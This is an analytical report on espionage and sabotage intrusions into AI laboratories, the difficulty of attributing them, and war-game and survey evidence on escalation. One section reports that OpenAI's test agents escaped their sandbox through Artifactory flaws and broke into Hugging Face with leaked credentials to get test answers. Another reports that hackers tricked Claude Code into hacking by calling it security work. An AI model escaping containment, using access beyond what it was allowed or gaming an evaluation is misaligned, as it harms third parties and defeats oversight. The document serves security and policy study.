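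Paganini's headline overstates this evidence. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a former official who called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" but said that most of the American delegation interpreted them as a tacit admission. The Chinese Foreign Ministry rejected the *Journal*'s report as a distortion of the facts.

If the American interpretation is right, the footholds became useful as a threat only after they were discovered. This counts against the argument that a secret foothold makes a poor deterrent because revealing it destroys it. American defenders had found some of the footholds but could not be sure they had found the rest, and the hackers had shown that they could come back. A state with access to hundreds of networks can still threaten its rival after the rival discovers a few of its footholds, but a state with only one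 foothold in one AI laboratory would lose its threat if that foothold were found.

*The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, similarly describes China's hacking apparatus as a source of peacetime leverage as well as a wartime weapon. On that view, China could pre-position without having decided to attack. Its leaders may hope that the threat of disruption will make an attack unnecessary, though an American president would still have to plan for one.

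The United States responded to the discovery with public warnings, the operation against the botnet and diplomatic complaints. In May 2026, *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026) was still urging President Trump to raise the intrusions with President Xi when they met in Beijing. The government had concluded with high confidence that a rival was preparing to attack its infrastructure, and it did not respond with force, which is evidence against the idea that such a conclusion leads quickly to a fight. But the discovery came in peacetime, when the government could evict intruders one network at a time and had no reason to think an order to attack was close.

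### American footholds in Iran and Russia

The United States has reportedly pre-positioned itself in other countries' infrastructure too. In February 2016, *The New York Times* described an American plan called Nitro Zeus, which journalists had learned about through research for a documentary on Stuxnet. The plan called for American forces to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and important parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and war followed. Thousands of people took part in the preparations, which included placing implants in Iranian networks. The government shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear agreement.

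American officials presented Nitro Zeus as an option for the president short of full-scale war. An Iranian engineer who found one of the implants would have had no way to know that. The diplomacy succeeded and the United States never carried out the plan, so the case also shows that a state may spend years preparing an attack it would rather not make. It is not publicly known whether Iran found any of the implants before the press reports, so the case offers little evidence of how a victim reacts to finding an implant.

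The Russian case is more informative about signaling. In June 2019, the *Times* reported that the United States had stepped up its intrusions into Russia's power grid and was placing potentially crippling software there, after years of mainly reconnaissance. The year before, Washington had publicly accused Russian government hackers of breaking into American energy companies, and had cited those intrusions when it imposed sanctions. The newspaper's sources described the American implants as partly a warning. White House security officials told the paper they had no national security concerns about its story, which suggested that they didn't mind if the Russians read it.

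President Trump called the report untrue and accused the newspaper of virtual treason. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that if the report was true, cyberwar against Russia was hypothetically possible. Russia did not openly retaliate in any way that can be traced to the report. By then, both governments may have regarded footholds in each other's grids as normal, or Russia may have doubted the story after Trump denied it.

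In both cases the public learned of the footholds from journalists who had talked to the intruder's side, whereas investigators working for the victims exposed Volt Typhoon, so the cases are hard to compare closely. Even so, when American officials describe Chinese access to a water plant as preparation for an attack, they know from their own plans that such preparation can be a precaution, but they can't safely assume that China's is.

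### Utilities that supply AI data centers

An AI data center depends on outside electricity, communications lines and often water for cooling, so a saboteur might break into a utility and never touch the laboratory's own network. CISA and its partners warned that Volt Typhoon's access to control systems could have let it disrupt server-room cooling or energy and water controls. At a large data center, this would be the kind of visible cyberattack that proponents of MAIM place between covert sabotage and missiles. A laboratory with backup power and recent saved copies of its model might lose only days to a blackout, but damage to the equipment that delivers the power could take far longer to repair.

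The same foothold could equally be part of a general war plan. A power company may serve a naval base, a city and a data center through neighboring substations, and an intruder with the company's passwords could disrupt power to any of them. Investigators examining the company's network could tell that someone was preparing to cut off power, but not necessarily to whom.

Coincidence would also make the threat look more specific to AI than it was. There are about 3,000 electric utilities in the United States. Suppose a foreign service had footholds in 200 of them, chosen without any thought of AI, and ten large AI data centers each bought power from a different utility. There would be about an even chance that at least one of those ten utilities had a foothold. Officials worried about an AI race might take that single foothold as evidence of a plan to stop a training run. They would have better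 evidence if footholds were far more common at utilities that supplied AI sites than at similar utilities that did not, or if the intruder had copied drawings of the lines that fed the data center.

There appears to be no public evidence that Volt Typhoon has targeted AI data centers. The official advisory and Lumen's account list targets in sectors ranging from telecommunications to emergency services, but neither lists AI developers or their data centers. California and Texas have many AI companies and data centers, but Hawaii does not, and the military explanation covers all three states. Some Energy Department laboratories run supercomputers used in AI research, but the department also maintains the nuclear arsenal, so a breach there might have nothing to do with AI.

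The dates also suggest that the footholds weren't originally aimed at AI. By February 2024 some were at least five years old, so the hackers established them before ChatGPT appeared and before companies began building the current generation of giant data centers. This doesn't rule out a later interest in AI. Horka warned that Lumen's observations were incomplete, and an intelligence service that already had access to a utility could use it against the utility's new customers without breaking in again.

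Attackers could also use data centers to disrupt the power grid. AI training can cause sudden jumps in electricity consumption, and *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a warning that attackers might exploit this by hijacking cloud accounts. An intruder in a data center's controls may therefore be trying to cause a blackout and have no interest in the AI models there.

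### Why a laboratory is harder to read than a water plant

The choice of target is much weaker evidence of an intruder's purpose at an AI laboratory, because a laboratory is full of secrets that spies would want. If spies and saboteurs are equally likely to target a laboratory, finding an intruder there leaves the probability that the intruder is preparing an attack at 10%, compared with 69% at the small utility. The intruder's behavior is also much weaker evidence at a laboratory.

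| What investigators find | At a small water utility | At an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state's foothold | Suggests attack preparation, since there is little to learn | Fits espionage, theft or sabotage |
| Copies of technical documents | Suggests planning for damage if they describe the controls | Valuable to a competitor in their own right |
| Long quiet periods with renewed passwords | Suggests that the intruder is saving the access for later | May mean that a spy is waiting for the next model |
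| Attempts to reach the control systems | Strong evidence of attack preparation | Weaker evidence if the same machines hold training records |

Telecommunications companies are a closer comparison because they are both critical infrastructure and rich sources of intelligence. Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, broke into companies including AT&T and Verizon and spied on the calls and texts of political figures. DomainTools' *Salt Typhoon* (2024) concluded that the group seemed to be aimed at collecting intelligence. It also quoted a warning that access to a provider's core routers would let hackers redirect traffic, install malicious software or launch new attacks. Calling the intrusions espionage therefore depends on a judgment about what the hackers wanted, because their access would have allowed much more.

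Officials who found a similar intruder in an AI laboratory would probably also call it espionage at first, particularly if it was copying research every week. If they came to doubt that label, they would have less evidence to check it against. Investigators of Volt Typhoon could see a pattern in the locations and services of its many victims, and the dispute over Taiwan gave them a plausible occasion for an attack. There are only a handful of leading AI laboratories, and all are obvious targets for spies, so even finding the same intruder in every one would not show whether it was there for espionage or sabotage.

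## Intrusions found at AI developers, and the difficulty of knowing who was behind them

AI companies have disclosed few intrusions, and outsiders often can't check who was responsible. In early 2023, a hacker entered an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and copied details of the company's technology. According to *The New York Times*, which revealed the breach in July 2024, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and therefore saw no threat to national security.

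They may have been right, but OpenAI did not publish its evidence. It also had less information than an intelligence agency, which could have compared the hacker's methods with those of known foreign services. Buchanan's argument concerns governments interpreting intrusions, whereas OpenAI interpreted this one alone and closed the matter.

### The rest of the public record

OpenAI attributed a later attempt to SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group. In October 2024, it reported that the group had sent OpenAI employees emails carrying malicious software, and that the company's defenses had stopped the emails.

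Chinese developers have made accusations too. In January 2025, while its R1 model was attracting worldwide attention, DeepSeek restricted new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. An expert from the Chinese security firm QAX told state television that the computers trying to guess passwords all had American IP addresses. But an IP address identifies only the last machine in a chain, and hackers routinely work through machines in other countries.

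A campaign that Google uncovered shows how misleading IP addresses can be. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes how a group called UNC6508 broke into medical research institutions in the United States and Canada. Google links UNC6508 to China, but the group used only American IP addresses to log in to one victim's administrator account and collect the stolen email. One of the addresses belonged to a hijacked home router.

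At that institution, the group entered a server for research surveys in September 2023. Three months later it installed a program that recorded passwords and copied itself into every software update. After more than a year, the hackers used those passwords to take over an administrator's account. They created an email rule with the misspelled name "Patroit" that secretly forwarded messages to a Gmail account if they contained chosen words related to AI, military strategy, drones, offensive hacking or medicine. Google observed activity until November 2025, then disabled the account and published its findings in June 2026.

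Google has high confidence that a single group was responsible, because the intrusions shared infrastructure, targets and an unusual program. The published evidence that the group is Chinese is less direct, and is mostly based on what the group searched for. One search term was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that broke out in the Chinese province of Guangdong in July 2025. Google also concluded that the motive was espionage, although the program could run any command on the server. AI was only one of the group's many interests, so the case is better evidence about universities and hospitals that do AI research than about frontier laboratories.

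The security firm CrowdStrike found that hackers linked to China carried out more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies and especially sought AI assets (Washington Times, 2026). CrowdStrike can count only the attacks that it or others detected and attributed. If defenders identified China-linked attacks half as often as other states' attacks, China's share of all attacks would be about 73%. If they identified China-linked attacks twice as often, it would be about 41%.

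The public record can't show how many foreign intelligence services are inside AI laboratories now, because it omits intrusions that nobody detected and those that companies detected but kept secret, as OpenAI did for more than a year. It is also poor evidence that nobody has sabotaged a training run, since successful sabotage may look like an ordinary failure.

### Copying a model through its answers

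Discussions of Chinese theft often cover distillation too. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The US government issued an advisory on distillation that September.

Such accounts may break a company's terms of use, but their holders send questions to a public service and never enter the company's internal network. They can't read training logs or stop a training run, and they leave no foothold that a government could later use for sabotage. The company can also close the accounts. The cybersecurity dilemma therefore hardly arises, however valuable the copied answers are.

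Distillation and hacking are easy to confuse in political debate. In October 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post, the US congressman Ro Khanna warned that Chinese theft of advanced AI models could undermine America's technological lead. An official who has heard many such warnings, and does not know which of them are about distillation, may overestimate how often Chinese hackers have broken into laboratories, and would then be quicker to see a new foothold as part of a campaign.

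### The intruder at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had spent a weekend inside its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions by itself. The company did not know whose agents they were or which model they used. It thought someone had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely downloadable model that had none. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

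Hugging Face's defenders had found the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts and connects weak signals. When they tried to analyze the intruder's commands with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they resembled an attack. They then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could still describe the culprit only as an AI agent framework.

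The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they could fetch software through a program called Artifactory, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get out.

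OpenAI's later technical report describes the sequence of events. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. On July 10, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on a message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory. On July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers when they processed it. Other agents then ran commands on those servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrative access across several clusters of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

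OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network, and the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory. OpenAI patched the flaws it found and resumed such tests on July 7. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an independent review by the research institute METR later found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face.

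The two companies identified the source of the breach almost by accident. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19, an alert with no apparent connection to Hugging Face led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity on its own network. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's conference talk, Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because the intruder had used them.

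Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The server name alone would not have shown who was responsible, since an outside hacker could have broken into OpenAI and attacked from there. OpenAI's own records removed that doubt. Identifying the source took nine days from the first confirmed compromise on July 11.

Hugging Face concluded from what the intruding agents accessed that they had been trying to cheat on a test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

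Their behavior before that was harder to interpret. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had sent every destructive cloud command with a setting that simulates the action without performing it. He took this as a sign that they weren't trying to break anything. But an intruder can also use simulated commands to learn whether it has permission to run the real ones, so a saboteur waiting for orders would have good reason to run the same tests.

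### If the companies had been in rival states

Schneier writes that the same incident would be an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. One reason to think so is that OpenAI and Hugging Face could compare stolen credentials within hours, whereas a Chinese laboratory that discovered what its models had done would have to consider American sanctions and prosecution before calling the victim. Its government might also forbid it to reveal what an unreleased model could do.

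Without that call, American investigators might have found a Chinese laboratory's server name in the records, along with stolen credentials and tests of destructive commands. They would also have found that the intruder altered a private code repository on July 13, although nobody merged or released the change. They could have correctly concluded from this that a Chinese laboratory's models were responsible, but they would probably also have concluded, wrongly, that someone had ordered the attack.

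An admission might not have persuaded them, because a government caught spying could also blame a runaway test. Suppose that officials think there is a 5% chance of an accident and a 95% chance that the state ordered the operation. Suppose too that a laboratory would claim an accident in 90% of real accidents and, as a cover story, in 30% of ordered operations. The claim raises the probability of an accident only to:

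P(accident | claim) = (0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 14%

If the laboratory can produce test records that satisfy outside inspectors in 90% of accidents, while a state could forge such records in only 2% of operations it had ordered, the probability of an accident rises to 70%. OpenAI had CrowdStrike check its key findings and gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access for an independent assessment. To do the same, a Chinese laboratory would have to show foreign inspectors how its unreleased model had reasoned and what it could do, which is much of what a foreign intelligence service would break in to learn.

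Schneier's prediction may still be too strong. The United States did not use force over Volt Typhoon, and Hugging Face suffered far less than a utility might in an attack. An escaped model would be more dangerous if it got into a frontier laboratory's training controls during a military confrontation. The government whose company had built the model might not know what had happened either, and could deny the attack in good faith until the company reported it.

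### How investigators identify an intruder

Investigators usually start with technical traces, such as the programs an intruder leaves behind and the language of any notes in them. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes a campaign in which two versions of a malicious program contained the same 80-byte encryption key. Two programmers would not pick the same key by chance, so the match is good evidence that the versions had a common origin. The investigators also found notes in simplified Chinese and a cluster of servers in Hong Kong. These are weaker evidence, because anyone can write notes in Chinese or rent a server in Hong Kong. The investigators said only that they were "consistent with" a China-based group.

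Investigators trace the servers, internet addresses and payments behind an operation, but relay networks make this difficult. QTFY, the Chinese company behind a hacking operation that US authorities disrupted in August 2026, had a relay network that could make an intrusion appear to come from the victim's own area. Its customers included China's Ministry of State Security and military, according to Columbia Gorge News.

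An intruder's working hours, holidays, repeated mistakes and choice of files can also help investigators identify it. These habits are harder to fake, because an intruder pretending to be from another country has to do so consistently for months and may have to ignore the files it wants.

The best evidence often comes from outside the victim's network. An intelligence service may have intercepted the hackers' conversations, recruited an informant or broken into the computers the hackers work from, as the NSA did to the group it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. Such intrusions contribute to the cybersecurity dilemma, but they can keep a government from blaming the wrong country. Governments rarely publish this evidence, so neither the accused state nor the public can check it.

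Finally, investigators have to establish who gave the orders. Evidence that QTFY's hackers entered a laboratory would not show whether a Chinese ministry, the military or another customer had paid them.

Several clues together are convincing only if an impostor could not have planted them all. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a country is responsible for an intrusion, and each of two clues is ten times as likely to appear if it is. The first clue raises the probability to 91%, and the second raises it to 99% if the two are independent. If anyone able to forge one clue would have forged the other as well, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 91%.

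### Two successful deceptions

On February 9, 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It took down the Games' website and interfered with wireless networks and ticketing. Researchers called the program Olympic Destroyer and within days found similarities to tools used by both North Korean and Chinese groups.

The strongest clue in Olympic Destroyer pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record of how a program was built, called the Rich header, and the one in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched the one in a Lazarus program. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky then compared the header with the code around it and found that it listed much older tools than those used to build the program, so someone had copied it to frame Lazarus.

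About two weeks after the attack, *The Washington Post* reported that US intelligence officials blamed Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. The officials said the Russians had also used North Korean internet addresses. In October 2020, the United States charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks. Russia denied involvement.

Turla, a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, deceived investigators without forging evidence. In October 2019, British and American agencies reported that it had taken over servers and tools belonging to Iranian hackers. Turla searched for networks that the Iranians had already penetrated, entered through their backdoors and copied some of the data they had stolen. The agencies thought the Iranians were almost certainly unaware of this. Investigators who traced such an intrusion to an Iranian server would have been right about who ran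 the server but wrong to blame Iran for the intrusion. British analysts had earlier made the opposite mistake, attributing two of the tools to Turla before concluding that the Iranians had probably written them.

Turla's method would be especially dangerous in an AI laboratory. Suppose China has a foothold there for watching a training run, and Russian hackers find it and use it to corrupt the run. The victim would discover both the damage and the Chinese foothold. China could truthfully deny the sabotage, but hardly anyone in Washington would believe it.

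| Intrusion | Culprit named | Published evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum, early 2023 | A private individual | None | Public 15 months after the staff were told |
| Medical research institutions, from September 2023 | A group linked to China | Shared programs and infrastructure, search terms | 33 months |
| Winter Olympics, February 2018 | Russian military intelligence | Criminal charges | Two weeks for unnamed officials, 32 months for charges |
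| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's models | Matching credentials, server name and storage account | Nine days |

The companies solved the Hugging Face case fastest because the owner of the intruding models helped. The Olympics case also took only two weeks to solve, but officials who feared the imminent loss of a training run might not wait that long.

### Who would gain from framing an AI power

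A state that lagged behind both the United States and China might gain most if each sabotaged the other's AI projects. Russia would be an obvious suspect because it has practiced both kinds of deception, but there is no public evidence that it has tried this at an AI laboratory. The risk would be considerable, because both powers might turn on the state responsible if they discovered the deception.

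A spy may also imitate another country just to avoid blame, and could start a confrontation without wanting one. UNC6508 may have used American addresses for this reason. An ally of the victim might frame a common enemy in the hope of tougher policy against it. A company could blame foreign hackers for a failed training run to reassure its investors, or use the accusation to seek restrictions on a competitor.

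An intruder can most easily frame another country when the victim already suspects it. An American laboratory that expects Chinese sabotage may accept a few notes in Chinese and some Chinese IP addresses as evidence, though it would question similar evidence pointing to Brazil. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can deter without attribution, but if the leading powers openly threatened each other's laboratories, framing one of them would be easier because the intruder would not have to invent a motive.

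### What changes when AI carries out the intrusion

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used its Claude Code model against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies. Just Security reports that the hackers built a framework that let Claude operate hacking tools, and tricked it by presenting the task as security work. Claude did roughly 80% to 90% of the work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

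Anthropic had an unusual advantage in investigating the hackers because they were using its service and it could examine their requests. But it did not publish technical evidence that would let outsiders check the attribution. Hackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers leave no record of their requests with its developer. AI companies may therefore have important evidence about some foreign operations and know nothing about others. A foreign government is also unlikely to accept the word of a company that competes with its country's companies.

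Artex, a tool that automates intrusions, makes several familiar clues to an attacker's identity less useful. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that its developer is Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer who denied responsibility for its misuse and withdrew it in October 2026. Copies still circulate. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet. The tool has no model of its own, and attackers mostly run it with Chinese models because they are cheap and capable and seldom refuse requests. A victim could find a Chinese tool running a Chinese model and still have little evidence that the attacker was Chinese.

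AI agents also obscure the working hours and coding style that can help identify an attacker. They can work through the night and on holidays, and different groups using the same model may produce similar code. Investigators can still learn from the choice of targets, the servers used and, if they can recover them, the goals a human set for the agent.

US officials have nevertheless become more confident about who used Artex against their own agencies. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* report of December 4, 2026. A month earlier, the CIA and other spy agencies had found a breach of an intelligence system, and early signs had pointed to China. Officials now thought hackers tied to China were most likely responsible. Some officials and experts thought such hackers had probably also breached the FBI's National Crime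 Information Center and the Agriculture Department. Criminals use Artex too, so the attribution evidently rested on more than the tool. SpyCloud, a security firm, had obtained data from a server that the hackers apparently rented. The extent of the damage was unclear.

Faster intrusions may also change when states break in. The FBI reports that some Artex intrusions gained privileged access in less than three hours, and OpenAI's agents needed under 13 hours to spread across Hugging Face's clusters. A government confident of getting in that quickly would have less need to keep a foothold in a rival laboratory for months, so there would be fewer to discover in peacetime. But it would still have to learn how the laboratory runs its training before it could sabotage a run subtly. Joe Lin, who heads an American offensive hacking company, told the news site Nextgov/FCW that such speed sacrifices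 stealth and depth. Defenders might therefore notice the intruder sooner, but have only hours to decide who it is and what it wants.

Investigators would also have to consider whether anyone had sent the intruder. OpenAI never told its AI agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and it didn't learn of the intrusion until a week after the agents had stopped. A government that sincerely promised to keep its hackers out of foreign laboratories could still find that a domestic company's agents had broken into one.

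## War games, surveys and incident records on whether intrusions escalate

Researchers who study how people and governments respond to cyberattacks mostly find restraint. Their results are evidence against Buchanan's warning that a victim may treat a spy's foothold as the start of an attack. But most of the studies concern attacks that did visible harm, not the intrusions at issue in the cybersecurity dilemma, which have yet to do any. Buchanan and Cunningham accept that surveys, simulations and past cases show little link between cyberattacks and escalation, but they think a crisis between great powers could turn out differently.

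### What the public would support

In a study published in full in 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the means of an attack matters to people when the damage is the same. According to their early account on the website Good Authority, almost 1,100 Americans read about an attack on critical infrastructure carried out with computers, aircraft or nuclear weapons. The harm was severe in some versions and milder in others. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents supported airstrikes in return for a cyberattack, compared with 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear one.

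Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, and may also find it less frightening because the deaths would come slowly and the culprit would be harder to identify. Marks (2019) reports in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* that many respondents would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack as damaging as an airstrike.

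Deaths still make a large difference to public support for retaliation. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed 2,028 people television news reports of cyber or conventional terrorist attacks. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, cite this among the studies that found support for retaliating against cyberattacks that cause casualties, and note that people preferred restraint after foreign interference in an election. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that Americans were also readier to retaliate when both political parties agreed on who was responsible. Copying training records kills nobody, and the parties might well disagree about who was responsible, so public pressure for a violent response would probably be low.

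Having a company as the victim might not reduce that pressure any further. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* describes an experiment by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave in which support for retaliation depended relatively little on whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military. Support for harsher retaliation rose steadily with the severity of the attack, without a clear threshold. Nobody seems to have tested how severe the public would consider the theft of a model's weights.

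Doubt about who carried out an attack does not reliably make people more restrained either. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point how the United States should respond to an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight civilians. The researchers varied whether it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no named sponsor. The easier it was for a state to deny involvement, the more often the cadets chose to escalate, but the milder their retaliation was.

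The way the researchers counted escalation may explain part of the first result. They included both armed retaliation for a cyberattack and retaliation against a proxy's state sponsor. Cadets who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate in either way, because the attack was already armed and came directly from a state. The second result is more useful for AI laboratories, because it suggests that officials who find a foothold of uncertain origin may do more than evict the intruder but stop well short of a military strike.

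### Crisis simulations

In the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019), Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano report on a crisis simulation with about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised one of two fictional nuclear-armed rivals in a territorial dispute. For half of them the crisis began with a cyber incident, and half could respond with cyber operations.

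Only 9.9% of the Americans, 15.8% of the Russians and 5.5% of the Israelis chose to escalate. Across the three countries, 10.5% escalated when the crisis had begun with a cyber incident and 10.3% when it had not. Cyber options also seem to have replaced some military ones. Among Americans who wanted a proportional response, about four in ten of those without cyber options recommended a show of military force, compared with about a quarter of those with them.

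Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations can offer a way out of a crisis. A critique from the Institute for Defense Analyses calls such claims extrapolations, because the studies did not directly test whether cyber operations calm a military crisis. That objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the finding that cyber incidents were no more provocative than other kinds of incident. A more serious limitation for the cybersecurity dilemma is that respondents chose how to respond at the start of the crisis and never faced the other side's reaction.

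*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes a war game in which participants playing Beijing preferred to wait, gather more intelligence and lobby other governments. In a related survey of 800 people, 52% chose de-escalation, 30% minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% more escalatory, offensive action.

Government officials were also cautious in war games held between 2011 and 2016, according to a study by Schneider that Jensen and Valeriano cite. They used offensive cyber weapons only after conventional strikes. They worried that using cyber weapons would increase the risk of nuclear war, so their restraint is partly evidence that they took the danger of escalation seriously.

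Most games can't show whether a threat prevented an attack, because nobody knows what a player who did nothing had been planning. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred*, solved this problem with a game called Tantalus, in which players chose an action, received any threats from the other players, and could then change their minds. In 394 games with 1,090 players, those planning a cyber operation were as likely to back down as those planning a conventional attack.

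However, players made far fewer threats against cyber operations and seemed resigned to them. If governments have the same attitude, they are less likely to panic over a foothold, but also less likely to warn a rival to stay out of their AI laboratories. Threats to retaliate by cyberattack were less effective than nuclear threats, a bad sign for MAIM, which relies heavily on the threat of cyber sabotage.

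### Access to a rival's nuclear command system

The closest parallel to a foothold in a prized AI project comes from a war game about nuclear weapons, run by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023). It had 580 players in 115 teams. About 71% were Americans, and most were senior professionals. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbor had stirred up an uprising in a border region. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbor had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

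The researchers told some teams that they had secret cyber access that could stop the neighbor from launching its nuclear weapons, and told others that the neighbor had such access to their own system. A third group faced both situations and a fourth faced neither.

| Who had access | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Teams that used their access, first scenario | Teams that used their access, second scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
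|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Both sides | 38% | About half as many | 92% | 11% |
| Only the neighbor | 28% | Had none | Had none | None |
| Neither side | 28% | Had none | Had none | None |

These results are almost the reverse of what the cybersecurity dilemma suggests. Teams that knew an enemy was inside their most sensitive network, and had no such access themselves, never used nuclear weapons, while those with access to the enemy's network became bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable the neighbor's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 planned a cyberattack, and 19 of the 39 combined it with other kinds of attack. More than 30% of the teams without access to the enemy's network wrote such access into their plans anyway. In an interview for the Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider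 recalled being baffled at first that uncertainty about cyber operations made players slower and more cautious, while having cyber capabilities often made them confident.

A government with a foothold in a rival AI laboratory might similarly overestimate what it could do with that foothold. The researchers told players that nobody knew how long their access would last, so the players had a reason to use it early, like the intruder in the earlier model of preemption. Their access was also much more reliable than a real saboteur's would be, because the researchers deliberately simulated a worst case.

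The vulnerable teams' restraint is harder to apply to AI. Many players said they held back because they doubted their nuclear weapons would work. A government that found a saboteur in an AI laboratory would normally have no such doubt, because its missiles and hackers would be unaffected.

The researchers told players that their neighbor's access could disable their weapons, so the game tested how players would respond to the most alarming conclusion, not whether they would mistake a spy for an attacker. Teams with no access of their own still did not use nuclear weapons. Some teams used them when both sides had access, but none of their written plans gave fear of the neighbor's access as the reason. This is strong evidence that such access does not automatically lead to war, but weaker evidence about smaller responses, such as retaliating against another laboratory.

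Some vulnerable teams took a different risk by giving junior commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or planning to automate the decision, so that the neighbor could not prevent retaliation. A government that feared sabotage of its AI project could make a comparable mistake by rushing the training run and cutting safety tests.

The nuclear results are based on few cases. If the four groups were about the same size, 21% of one group would be only about six teams. The teams also had no live opponent, so it is unclear whether their boldness would have led to war.

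### What the incident records contain

Ryan Maness, Valeriano and colleagues maintain a dataset of cyber operations between rival states. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* presents the second version, which lists 433 incidents between 2000 and 2020. Espionage accounts for 61% of them, simple disruption for 28%, and more serious damage for 10.7%. On a severity scale from one to ten, where ten means mass death, no incident scores above six.

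Victims gave in to the attacker in only 2.8% of the incidents. In the previous version of the dataset, which had 266 incidents, the figure was 4.5%. Both percentages work out to about 12 incidents, so the 167 added incidents apparently included no more concessions. This weakens Jon Lindsay's suggestion that finding an intruder can persuade a victim to settle.

The announcement gives no figure for how often victims escalated. In a separate study for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen concluded that cyber operations had been neither escalatory nor especially effective. Marks quotes their finding that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them." But in *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* (2020), Valeriano warned that researchers still knew very little about how cyber conflicts escalate.

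Even a destructive attack can lead to a diplomatic response. After Iranian hackers attacked Albania, its government considered invoking NATO's mutual defense clause but instead banned Iranian diplomats from the country.

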